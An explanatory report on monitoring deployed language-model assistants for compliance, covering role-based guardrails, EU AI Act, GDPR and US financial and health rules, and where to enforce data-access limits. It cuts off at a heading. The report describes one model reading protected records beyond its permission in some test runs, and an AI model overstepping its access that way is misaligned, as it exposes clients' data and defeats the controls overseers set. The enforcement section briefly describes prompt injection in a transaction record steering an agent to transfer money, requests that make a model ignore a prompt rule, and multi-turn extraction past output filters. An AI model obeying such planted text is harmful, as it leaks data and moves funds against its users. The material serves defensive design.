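# Continual compliance monitoring of deployed language models: guardrails per user group and the operations plan behind them

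## What is monitored, and for whom

Continual compliance monitoring means repeatedly checking that a deployed AI system follows the laws, standards and internal rules that apply to it. When the system runs on a large language model (software that generates text in response to text and increasingly operates other software), the provider and the deployer usually share this work. The provider develops the model or finished product and supplies it to others, and the deployer uses it with its own staff or customers. Few deployers have one set of rules for everybody. For example, a hospital's nurses and billing office see different records, and a bank's advisers may tell clients things that its cashiers may not. People who share permissions and rules form a user group, and a compliance check has to take account of the user's group.

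Monitoring should cover the whole system, because testing only the model would miss leaks that arise in other parts. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count the prompts, safety policies, document retrieval, memory, tools, monitoring components and human operators as parts of a language-model system. They point out that such a system can leak even when the underlying model is safe, because a user may retrieve documents they have no right to see.

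Common terminology for monitoring deployed AI is still only "nascent", according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US standards agency NIST that draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement of a system that is in at least partial working operation. Compliance monitoring, one of its six categories, measures adherence to relevant laws, regulations, standards, controls and guidelines. One workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Monitoring does not have to be constant to be continual. Some checks run on every request, while others can run on a nightly sample or once a quarter, provided they keep recurring for as long as the system is in use.

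### An invented bank

Suppose a bank gives its workforce an assistant that answers questions, finds documents and carries out small tasks. The assistant handles 40,000 conversations a day for three user groups. The bank and its figures are invented.

| User group | Conversations a day | Documents open to the group | Help with investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch staff | 36,000 (90%) | Staff handbook, product procedures | Facts about products, but no recommendation for a particular client |
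| Advisers | 3,200 (8%) | Staff handbook, product procedures, client portfolios | Facts, and draft recommendations for the adviser to review |
| Contractors | 800 (2%) | Staff handbook | None |

The groups' unequal sizes matter as much as their unequal permissions. The violation rate is the share of conversations or actions that break a given rule. If the assistant broke a rule in one of every ten contractor conversations and nowhere else, there would be 80 violations a day, but the bank's overall violation rate would be 0.2%. A manager who saw only the overall rate might reasonably think things were going well.

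### Launch tests and uptime dashboards

Providers and deployers commonly evaluate a system before they release it. Rao and colleagues consider these evaluations valuable but limited, because most take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. They also note that a language model can give different outputs for the same input, so one good answer does not guarantee another.

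Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, puts the difference between a launch test and monitoring into a short formalism. A configuration *c* bundles everything that shapes the system's behaviour: code, data, the definitions that transform the data, the model, the prompts and the computing environment. A specification *S* consists of a set of test cases, a list of measures and a threshold for each measure. The acceptance region *A(S)* contains every configuration that meets all the thresholds. An evaluation before launch estimates whether *c* lies in *A(S)*, and does so from a finite sample, so even a pass carries some chance of error. After launch the deployer has to maintain a condition that has no end date:

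*c*ₜ ∈ *A*(*S*ₜ) for every time *t*.

Both sides of this condition can change. The configuration changes when the deployer edits a prompt or the provider replaces the model, and the specification changes when a regulator issues a new rule. The system can also stop complying without any change to its components, because people start asking it different things. At the bank, the launch test might have consisted of questions about mortgages and annual leave. In March the bank starts selling a new savings product, and branch staff begin to ask which clients should buy it. The launch test did not cover the rule that now matters most.

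In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) uses the term "compliance fiction" for the belief that a system that was compliant when it was evaluated remains so afterwards. Dussert proposes that deployers treat compliance as a signal computed continuously from live use, instead of relying on a single audit. This is a design argument, and the paper's experiment does not test how often deployed systems become non-compliant. It measures how well small models grade 49 prepared examples.

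Uptime monitoring tracks processor load, response time and error counts. Rao and colleagues put it in a separate category, operational monitoring, although its figures may appear on the same screen as compliance figures. Dussert observes that the usual tools show technical performance well but don't measure compliance. If the bank's assistant shows a client's portfolio to a contractor in 1.2 seconds without a software error, the uptime dashboard records a success. A sudden fall in response time might mean that a safety check has stopped running, but somebody has to look at the content of the conversation and at who was asking to establish a violation.

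Continual compliance monitoring carries out that inspection both during conversations and after them. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) distinguishes offline auditing, which examines historical logs, from runtime monitoring, which follows the system as it operates and can be combined with intervention. Someone auditing last week's logs may find that the assistant sent a client the wrong document, but only a check at runtime could have stopped it.

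### One request, from sign-in to log

When an adviser types "Summarise the Okafor portfolio and book a review meeting for next week", the steps that follow depend on the product, but two vendors' technical documents give a fair picture of them. Microsoft describes the route of a prompt through its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* sets out the checks that its NeMo Guardrails software can add around a model. Both documents describe how a product should work, but neither measures how reliably it does.

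**Sign-in.** The bank's identity system confirms who the user is and looks up their role. Access control is the rules, and the software enforcing them, that determine who may read or change which data. Most large organisations use some form of role-based access control (RBAC), which assigns permissions to roles and roles to people. An adviser can open client portfolios because she holds the role of adviser. When she moves to another job, the bank changes her role and doesn't need to change the permissions on each document.

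**Input check.** Before the message reaches the model, it passes through a guardrail, a check outside the main model that can block or change a request, an answer or an action. NVIDIA's software can allow, alter or reject the message at this point. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, input guardrails are typically used to detect attempts to talk the model out of its rules, keep the conversation on permitted topics and mask personal data. Some guardrails, called guard models, are themselves language models or classifiers. Others are deterministic checks, in which ordinary software always makes the same decision for the same request and permissions.

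**Document retrieval.** The model's training did not cover the Okafor portfolio, so the assistant searches the bank's files and adds relevant passages to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and Microsoft calls it grounding. In Copilot, the search covers only what the signed-in user has permission to open. A further guardrail can filter or alter the passages before the model receives them.

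**Model and tool call.** The model writes a summary from the question, the passages and the bank's standing instructions. To book the meeting, it sends the calendar software a structured request, known as a tool call. A model that acts through tools is called an agent. Another guardrail can examine the tool call, including the values the model filled in, and the result that comes back. The stakes are low for a calendar entry, but the same mechanism could issue a refund or change an address.

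The **output check** is the last guardrail. It inspects the answer and can pass it, block it or edit it, for instance to remove an account number that the adviser did not ask for. NVIDIA notes that input and output checks are the most common types. A deployer with only these two has no guardrail on its document search or tool calls.

**Log.** Microsoft stores each Copilot prompt and response, with citations to the information behind the response. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance for 2026 from the body that oversees US securities brokers, suggests that firms also track which model version they used and when. A bank with several user groups also needs to record the user's role and each guardrail's decision. Reviewers, or a judge (a language model that grades logged conversations against written criteria), can then go through the log. Copilot users can delete their chat history, so a deployer's compliance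 record should not depend on that history.

If a contractor types the same sentence and the permissions are correct, the search returns nothing from the portfolios and the model has nothing to reveal. If somebody has misconfigured the permissions, the rest of the sequence may not help much. The input check passes the request because it is polite and on topic, and the output check receives an ordinary portfolio summary. The violation is detectable only from the text and the user's role together, so a check that never receives the role cannot catch it.

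A guardrail can allow a request that the rules forbid (an incorrect approval), as when the contractor gets the summary, or block one that they permit (a false denial), as when the adviser cannot get it. False denials don't leak data, but an adviser who is wrongly blocked often enough may well start copying client data into another tool.

### Three kinds of limit

*Data-access limits* determine who may read or change what. They are the third column of the bank's table. Given the document and the role, software can determine whether access is allowed without interpreting any prose. The bank could enforce these limits at several points on the path above, and the choice of point matters a good deal.

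*Limits of conduct and ethics* govern what the assistant may say or do with information that the user is allowed to have. Some are the same for everybody, such as a ban on demeaning remarks about clients. The rule on investment recommendations differs by group, much as EU guidelines distinguish between groups of financial staff. In its *Guidelines for the assessment of knowledge and competence* (2015), ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, sets a higher standard of knowledge for staff who give investment advice than for staff who only give information, and tells firms to distinguish the two roles clearly in their descriptions of responsibilities. Staff who lack the qualification or the experience may provide these services only under supervision, for at most four years. ESMA's guidelines for crypto-asset firms, which have applied since July 2026, also set separate criteria for information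 and for advice, according to the law firm Elvinger Hoss' *ESMA’s guidelines on knowledge and competence of staff employed by CASPs* (2026).

The 2015 guidelines concern human competence and do not mention AI assistants. The bank's rule is an inference from them, because an assistant that writes advice for a cashier to read out would defeat the purpose of barring cashiers from advising clients. To apply the rule, a deployer has to distinguish information from recommendations. "This fund charges 0.4% a year" is information, and "Mrs Okafor should move her savings into this fund" is a recommendation. "Most clients in her position choose this fund" falls somewhere between them, and the deployer has to decide how to classify it before anyone can count violations. Users also change groups, so a trainee who qualifies in June comes under different rules in July.

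*Regulatory limits* come from outside the organisation. FINRA treats its rules as technologically neutral, so the duties of supervision, recordkeeping and fair dealing still apply when a firm uses a language model for the work. These limits differ between user groups because legal duties depend on what people do and where they do it. An adviser's exchange about a client may fall under rules on advice that don't cover a contractor's question about building access, and a contractor who works from another country may be subject to that country's law. Alamdari and colleagues note that requirements vary by product, sector and jurisdiction. Their examples from finance include a ban on processing any transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. Other rules, such as the rule that a firm must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives, apply over time, so a single conversation isn't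 enough to check whether an assistant has complied.

The three kinds of limit overlap. For example, the contractor who reads a portfolio violates the bank's access rules and quite possibly data-protection law. Distinguishing the three is still useful because they require different checks and usually belong to different departments.

### Where the practice came from

Developers were testing and monitoring software throughout its life before language models existed. By 2008, Rao and colleagues write, they were converging on DevOps, which *Machine Learning Operations* (2024) describes as a tighter coupling of development and operation, with as much automation as possible. MLOps extended this to systems that learn from data. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes how MLOps teams compare a system's behaviour over time with a baseline and attach an action to each threshold. For language models the established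 term is now LLMOps, according to *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026). LLMOps practitioners usually start from a model that someone else trained, so, as Alenezi notes, they often revise a prompt or a document collection instead. Compliance monitoring keeps the thresholds and prepared responses of MLOps and adds legal and ethical limits to the technical ones. The deployer records them in an operations plan, which specifies who checks what, how often, against which limits, and what happens when a limit is crossed.

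The evidence on how well this monitoring works is uneven. Legal texts set out a deployer's duties but don't show that any given check will fulfil them. Analysis of a system's design can prove that a control in one place will miss a fault in another, as with the contractor's request. Experiments measure the errors of models and guardrails, though only on cases that researchers chose. Repeated tests of live models can reveal that behaviour has changed, but often leave the cause unknown. Organisations that run monitored systems know most about daily practice, but they have reasons to describe their own favourably. Incident records prove that failures occur but not how often, because people don't report conversations that go well. Surveys record what people say they do, which may differ from what they actually do.

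## What laws and standards require after deployment

A deployer's duties after launch depend mainly on what its staff use the assistant for and whose data the assistant can reach. Most of the monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act apply to a list of high-risk uses, and many internal assistants fall outside that list. Data-protection law and professional rules still apply to those assistants. From here on, the bank example assumes that the bank has its head office in the EU and owns a US broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for clients.

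### When the AI Act treats a system as high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in *Annex III* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Those purposes include evaluating people's creditworthiness (except to detect financial fraud), deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers' performance.

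Article 6(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also meet a condition such as performing only a narrow procedural task or, as William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* summarises it, improving the result of work that a person has already finished. The exemption never covers a system that profiles individuals.

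The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, draws a fine distinction between high-risk and exempt uses of a chatbot, and one assistant could easily be used in both ways. A chatbot that answers a benefits officer's legal questions about a particular application is high-risk because its answers influence who receives care, while one that gives the officer facts such as the applicant's age is exempt, provided that the officer must review the information.

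In banking, the European Commission classes credit scoring for loans and mortgages as high-risk under the EU AI Act. It excludes systems that give customers tailored information, assess whether a product suits them or help them fill in a credit application, as long as those systems don't help assess creditworthiness. These examples are the Commission's interpretation, and a court could disagree.

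On this reading, the bank's assistant is not high-risk, but it could become so if loan officers began using it to assess mortgage applicants. The bank's monitoring could also create a high-risk system by accident. A judge that grades logged conversations for the assistant's violations only checks software, but it could become high-risk if managers also used it to rank cashiers by how well they handle clients, because evaluating workers is on the list of high-risk uses.

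A deployer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, requires the original provider to help in such a case once the high-risk duties begin to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. The provider will then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank's lawyers should check the supplier's terms for that exclusion before the lending department gets access.

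Outside the high-risk class, the Act requires little of a deployer after launch. The amended Article 4 requires it to take measures that support its staff's understanding of AI. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not supply a system of any risk class that foreseeably generates sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards that prevent this and correct observed or reported misuse. The European Parliament and Council mention runtime guardrails and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. The rule matters little for text-only assistants, but providers of image generators have to keep looking for misuse after release.

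### The dates after the 2026 amendment

Dussert reported in May 2026 that the high-risk duties had moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, "pending formal adoption". The European Parliament and Council signed the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The main high-risk chapter, which includes Articles 9 and 26, will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products.

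Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention, so on paper they have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But they can hardly operate alone, because the provisions that define a high-risk system and the requirements a provider would monitor it against start later. Planning for December 2027 is therefore reasonable, though this is an inference from how the articles fit together.

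Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has officially adopted for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on providers' quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

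If a system is already in use when the duties begin, the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Replacing the model underlying a language-model system is hard to classify under this rule, because the system's behaviour may change a great deal while the deployer's own design documents stay the same.

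### Who owes what for a high-risk system

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks, estimate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, add any that the monitoring data reveal, and adopt measures against them. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The article gives no figures, and it applies the thresholds to testing during development and before release, not to live traffic.

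Dussert argues that a static audit cannot satisfy this article. The wording partly supports this, since one audit at launch is not a "continuous iterative process". But the article requires only regular review, not a check on every conversation, and a provider might argue that a yearly review is regular.

The European Commission's *Article 72* gives the provider a second duty, which produces the monitoring data. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can evaluate whether the system still complies. Deployers may supply some of the data. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could include a guard model or another agent. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this monitoring is meant to let providers learn from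 experience of use and take corrective action in time.

Providers must write a post-market monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. Under the original Act, a template for the plan was due by February 2026 in a binding implementing act. Under the amended Article 72, guidance that includes a template is due by 2 September 2027. The duties for Annex III systems begin three months after that deadline, so a provider that waits for the template will have little time to design its data collection.

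The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions are vague about what to watch, the deployer has little to base its monitoring on. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system at the workplace.

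The Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Its definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The deployer must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider at most 15 days to report, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a delay by the bank in informing the provider could use up the provider's time. The first report may be incomplete.

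Article 73 also bars the provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that might obscure the cause, unless it has informed the authorities first. Engineers tend to respond to an incident by editing the prompt to see whether the problem goes away, so the team should save the prompt, model version and guardrail settings before anyone makes changes.

The AI Act makes several concessions to financial institutions. Under Article 26, a bank that follows the internal governance rules of EU financial law counts as having fulfilled the duty to monitor. This concession mentions only monitoring, so a cautious bank would assume that it must still suspend a dangerous system and notify the authorities. Banks that provide credit-scoring systems may build the post-market plan into their existing arrangements. Where equivalent reporting rules already apply, the AI Act requires the provider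 to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Commission issued draft guidance on incidents in September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a note by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations as examples of what a financial firm would still have to report.

### Personal data under the GDPR

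The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, applies to the bank's assistant today, whether or not the assistant is high-risk. The main duties fall on the bank as the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A supplier that handles the data on the bank's behalf is a processor and has its own security duties.

Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for a specified purpose and requires protection against unauthorised use. Article 25 applies the same limit to access, so a system's default settings must not open data to more people than the purpose requires. The GDPR does not mention advisers or contractors, so the bank has to decide which purposes each role serves and set permissions to match. For example, an adviser preparing for a review meeting needs the client's portfolio, but a contractor repairing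 the branch network does not.

Article 32 of the GDPR is the most useful provision for monitoring. It requires security measures appropriate to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing and evaluating whether they work. A deployer that set permissions correctly at launch and never tested them again would struggle to show that it had such a process. Article 5 also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, which in practice means keeping the test results.

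If the contractor receives a summary of the Okafor portfolio, the bank may have suffered a personal data breach even though the information never left the building. Under the GDPR, a breach includes unauthorised disclosure or access, and the recipient can be a colleague.

Logs contain personal data too, which makes it harder to decide how long to keep them. The GDPR forbids keeping such data in identifiable form for longer than necessary, while other laws set minimum periods. The AI Act's six-month rule does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. The bank therefore needs a reason for each retention period. It also needs to restrict access to logs of client portfolios at least as strictly as access to the portfolios.

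### Banking and securities in the United States

In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk that set the pattern for monitoring models in banks. They asked banks to validate a model before use and then monitor it continually, to check whether changes in products, clients or market conditions called for adjusting or replacing it, and whether any use beyond its original scope was valid. The bank's new savings product is such a change, because it brought questions that the launch test had not covered. The regulators also asked banks to monitor the models they bought, using results from their own business, and not to rely on the vendor's tests alone.

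It is less clear how far such guidance covers an assistant. The 2011 document defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A system that estimates loan losses fits this definition well, but one that drafts letters does not. Guidance also has less legal force than regulation, and regulators revise it, so a bank should work from its own regulator's current text. Checking a bought model on the bank's own cases is worthwhile whether or not the definition applies.

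Securities firms have more specific duties under FINRA's Rule 3110, which requires a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. A firm must have written procedures and designated supervisors, review correspondence with the public and internal communications about its securities business, and keep written evidence of the reviews. If an adviser sends a client a recommendation that the assistant drafted, the firm must supervise it as it would any other recommendation.

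It is less clear whether a firm must keep an adviser's private exchange with the assistant. A draft that she discards may never become a communication with anyone, but it may show how a bad recommendation came about. FINRA's 2026 guidance on generative AI, which suggests recording the model version, points towards keeping the exchange. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, requires broker-dealers to keep the business communications it covers for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. A firm that copied a single six-month retention setting from the AI Act would delete some of these records too early.

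### Health care

US health law comes closer than the GDPR to explicitly requiring user groups. The rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) bind health-care providers, insurers and some of their suppliers. Under HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard, a hospital must identify the people or classes of people in its workforce who need access to patient information, the categories of information they need and any conditions on that access. It must then make reasonable efforts to limit access accordingly. The standard does not apply to disclosures to a health-care provider for treatment. A doctor treating a patient may need the whole record while the billing office needs only dates and procedure codes, so an assistant that serves both has to apply different access limits to each.

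After launch, HIPAA's security rules also require the hospital to record and examine activity in systems that use electronic patient information, and to regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports. The hospital must also evaluate its safeguards periodically and when its operations or environment change. Connecting an assistant to patient records is such a change, and replacing the assistant's model may well be another.

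US law exempts some clinical decision-support software from medical-device regulation if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. If the software is a device, the hospital must report any death the software may have caused to both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration within ten working days. Manufacturers can get a plan of specified changes authorised in advance and then make those changes without a new application. This suits planned updates, but not unannounced changes by a model supplier.

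In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply from August 2028 to AI systems that are medical devices and need third-party assessment. Medical device law already requires incident reports, so Article 73 of the Act requires additional reports only for breaches of fundamental-rights law.

### Voluntary frameworks

An organisation with no high-risk system may still want a recognised structure for its monitoring. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, sorts the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Measure includes monitoring the behaviour of the system and its components in production. Manage includes a post-deployment plan with ways to collect users' reports, override or appeal the system's decisions, respond to incidents, control changes and retire the system. The framework also recommends monitoring pre-trained models as part of regular maintenance,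 a recommendation that applies to almost every deployer of a language model. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify organisations against it.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. The organisation must decide what to monitor, how and when, and keep evidence of the results. It must also run internal audits, correct failures and have senior management review the system. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets these requirements, and *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) lists documented monitoring as one of the conditions of certification. Certification is evidence of an orderly process, but it doesn't measure how often, for example, a bank's assistant reveals a portfolio to the wrong person.

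### How much monitoring is enough

The legal texts require organisations to monitor their systems and often specify who is responsible, but they rarely specify how good the monitoring must be. Article 72 requires a system "proportionate" to the technology and its risks, the GDPR requires "appropriate" security, and FINRA requires supervision that is "reasonably designed". These terms let one law cover both a village credit union and a global bank, but they are too general to determine a sample size. No provision discussed here specifies whether the bank must review 50 contractor conversations a day or all 800, or what rate of incorrect approvals is acceptable for a guardrail.

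Harmonised standards may eventually narrow the deployer's range of choices. For now, Gauci, drawing on NIST's survey of monitoring problems, describes a gap between what regulators expect and what anyone has validated, with no agreed metrics or standard procedures for systems in production. This is a reason to be cautious about any product that claims to make a deployer compliant by scoring its conversations. It doesn't justify waiting for the standards, because a regulator can still ask whether the deployer's choice was reasonable when it was made.

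The deployer's best answer is a record of what it chose to check, why, and what it did with the results. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight. It calls for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It also warns that many companies have a retention policy but cannot prove that it covers the AI system in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The main duties for the invented bank are as follows.

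| Duty | Who owes it | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to client data and regularly test the safeguards (GDPR) | The bank; also the supplier, for the security of data it processes | Map of roles to documents; dated results of access tests for each user group |
| Supervise securities business (FINRA) | The US broker-dealer | Written procedures; named reviewer; conversations reviewed and action taken |
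| Preserve business communications (Rule 17a-4) | The US broker-dealer | Retrievable messages and related records, for at least three years |
| Monitor use, suspend if necessary, keep logs (AI Act, Article 26)* | The bank, as deployer | Provider's instructions; trigger for suspension; logs for at least six months |
| Plan and run post-market monitoring (AI Act, Article 72)* | The provider | Monitoring plan; data received from the bank; analyses |
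| Report serious incidents (AI Act, Article 73)* | The provider, after immediate notice from the bank | Time of discovery; notices sent; saved configuration |

\* Only if the assistant takes on a high-risk use.

Half the table depends on that condition, so the bank should also keep a dated note of the assistant's intended purposes and why the bank considers them outside the high-risk class. Someone has to review the note whenever a department asks for a new use. They also have to compare it occasionally with what staff type, because loan officers who have found that the assistant is good at reading payslips may not think to ask before using it for that.

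## Where a data-access rule can be enforced

Data-protection law leaves the bank to decide which roles may read which documents, and the bank must then choose where its software enforces that decision. A check at any of several points could keep the Okafor portfolio from a contractor, but it would be much stronger at some points than at others.

| Place | Information the check uses | What it guarantees | How it fails |
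|---|---|---|---|
| Document store, before retrieval | User's identity; document's access list | The search gives the model no document that the list closes to the user | The list is wrong, or the text arrives by another route |
| Tool call | User, tool and the values filled in | No call outside the permitted set runs | A permitted call serves the wrong purpose |
| Prompt | The whole conversation and rules written in prose | Nothing | The model misapplies or ignores the rule |
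| Model's weights | User's permissions; list of training documents | The model adds no company data that its users could not already read | Permissions change after training |
| Model's activations | The model's internal state; user's permission level | Nothing, though leaks become rarer | Some requests still get through |
| Output | The finished answer, and sometimes the user's role | At most, that certain wording does not appear | The answer gives the same facts in other words |

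### Before retrieval

Document search ranks passages by how well they match a question, and permission plays no part in the ranking. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured the consequences in a store shared by several tenants, meaning customers or departments that use one system but must not see each other's data. Without a permission check, 98–100% of their test queries leaked another tenant's data. For a question *q* and a user *u*, they say, a secure search should return only

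{ *d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit },

where *D* is the document collection, *θ* the minimum relevance and *P* the access policy.

Software can apply these two conditions in either order. If the database tests permission during the search, it returns the best passages among those the user may read. If the software fetches the ten best matches first and then removes the forbidden ones, it may have none left. A contractor's question about client visits, for example, may match ten portfolio passages that the contractor may not read, and so go unanswered even though the handbook covers the subject. Arceo and Narsing consider filtering after the search safe but warn that it misses more permitted documents as the collection grows. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 studies of protection for retrieval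 systems. They cite an experiment in which filtering after retrieval still exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries. The disagreement may depend on what counts as exposure, since a passage removed before the model receives it does not reach the user but may still be stored in a log or a cache.

For the early check, the survey cites *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), which compared two designs using 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. In the first, application code searched one table, looked up details in another and merged the results. In the second, a single database query did all of this. Over 1,000 queries, the first design leaked in 0.2% of cases and the second in none.

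These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The 0.2% is two queries, and it came from simulated programming errors, so it depends on which errors the researchers chose to simulate. Zero leaks in 1,000 queries is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which at the bank could mean leaks in two contractor conversations a day. The early check's design is a better argument for it. Row-level security, a database feature, attaches the permission rule to the table itself, so the rule applies even to a carelessly written query, unless the assistant connects through an account that is exempt from it. Budigi and Sirigiri's printed example instead puts the permission condition in the query, where a programmer could still leave it out.

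Text can also reach the model by routes the search filter does not cover. Arceo and Narsing point out that systems often keep earlier material in a conversation without rechecking permissions. If an adviser moves to a branch job at noon, her morning's conversation may still contain the portfolio. Some systems also follow links from the first matching passage to related records. Thornton (2026) shows in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* that such a search can start from a harmless passage and reach restricted data, so the permission check has to cover every linked record as well as the first results.

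### At the tool call

An assistant that looks up balances or books meetings may bypass the document search. According to Arceo and Narsing, agents commonly call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's. If the assistant's account can read every client's balance, the banking system will treat its requests as authorised whoever the user is. Passing the user's identity with each call solves this, because the banking system can then apply the permissions she would have if she opened the screen herself. The check must also run on the bank's servers, since a user could alter or bypass software on her own computer.

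A call can have the right credentials and still not serve the user's purpose. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes how instructions hidden in a transaction record could lead an agent to transfer money to an attacker. If the agent acts for the adviser and she is allowed to make transfers, an ordinary permission check would allow this one. The proposed system puts a deterministic check between the agent and its tools and grants permissions for specific actions. It also considers where each value in a call came from, so an account number copied from an untrusted record can count against the transfer. In the developers' own test scenarios, the check blocked every unauthorised attempt and allowed every legitimate operation.

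*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several ways to narrow what a check at this point allows: limiting which tools an agent has, allowing a tool only when the current step needs it, restricting the values the agent may fill in, capping how much data comes back and limiting the authority a helper agent inherits. For example, the bank's balance lookup could return one number instead of the client's whole record. Narrower limits are more likely to block legitimate work, so the paper recommends measuring false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as the share of attacks prevented.

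The check is necessary even with a capable model. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest current models, read protected records prematurely in 13.9% of the runs where access was restricted, but never did so when its instructions included a checklist.

### In the prompt and on the output

The easiest place to put a rule is in the assistant's standing instructions, such as "The user is a contractor. Do not reveal client data." The model then has the rule, the question and the document together, so it can in principle apply distinctions that no access list records. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small open models and documents from a simulated medical system that included information the user was not cleared to see. With no rule, the models revealed restricted information in about 97% of cases. Adding the rule to the prompt reduced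 the rate to 9.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 42.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. Requests designed to make the Llama model ignore the rule raised its rate to 14.0%.

Larger current models would probably do better, but the forbidden text is still in the model's input, and nothing outside the model prevents it from appearing in the answer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that neither detecting malicious instructions nor training the model to behave well is enough by itself to stop people extracting private knowledge. They treat access control as a separate layer of defence.

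Many organisations already have filters that scan outgoing text for patterns such as account numbers. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) note in *Position* that these filters cannot detect whether an answer draws on data that the user receiving it is not allowed to see.

Liu and colleagues tested a wording filter that removed any run of eight tokens (words or parts of words) matching a protected document. The filter eliminated copied passages of 20 tokens. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous replies, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B, compared with 60.0% without the filter. The attacker had recovered only 3.3% after one question, so a deployer who tested the filter with single questions would have missed most of the leakage.

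A language model can judge meaning as well as wording. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) used one to filter both requests and answers by role. The test set was 389 questions about spells in a fantasy game where each type of character may read only its own spells. Based on the published precision and recall, the best version let through about 23 of 261 forbidden requests and blocked about 35 of 128 permitted ones. A conventional filter that matched roles against document labels let through about 5 and blocked about 32. The game is very different from banking, and the models were small, but the comparison gives little reason to replace a label check with a model's judgement where good labels exist.

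### Clearing every participant

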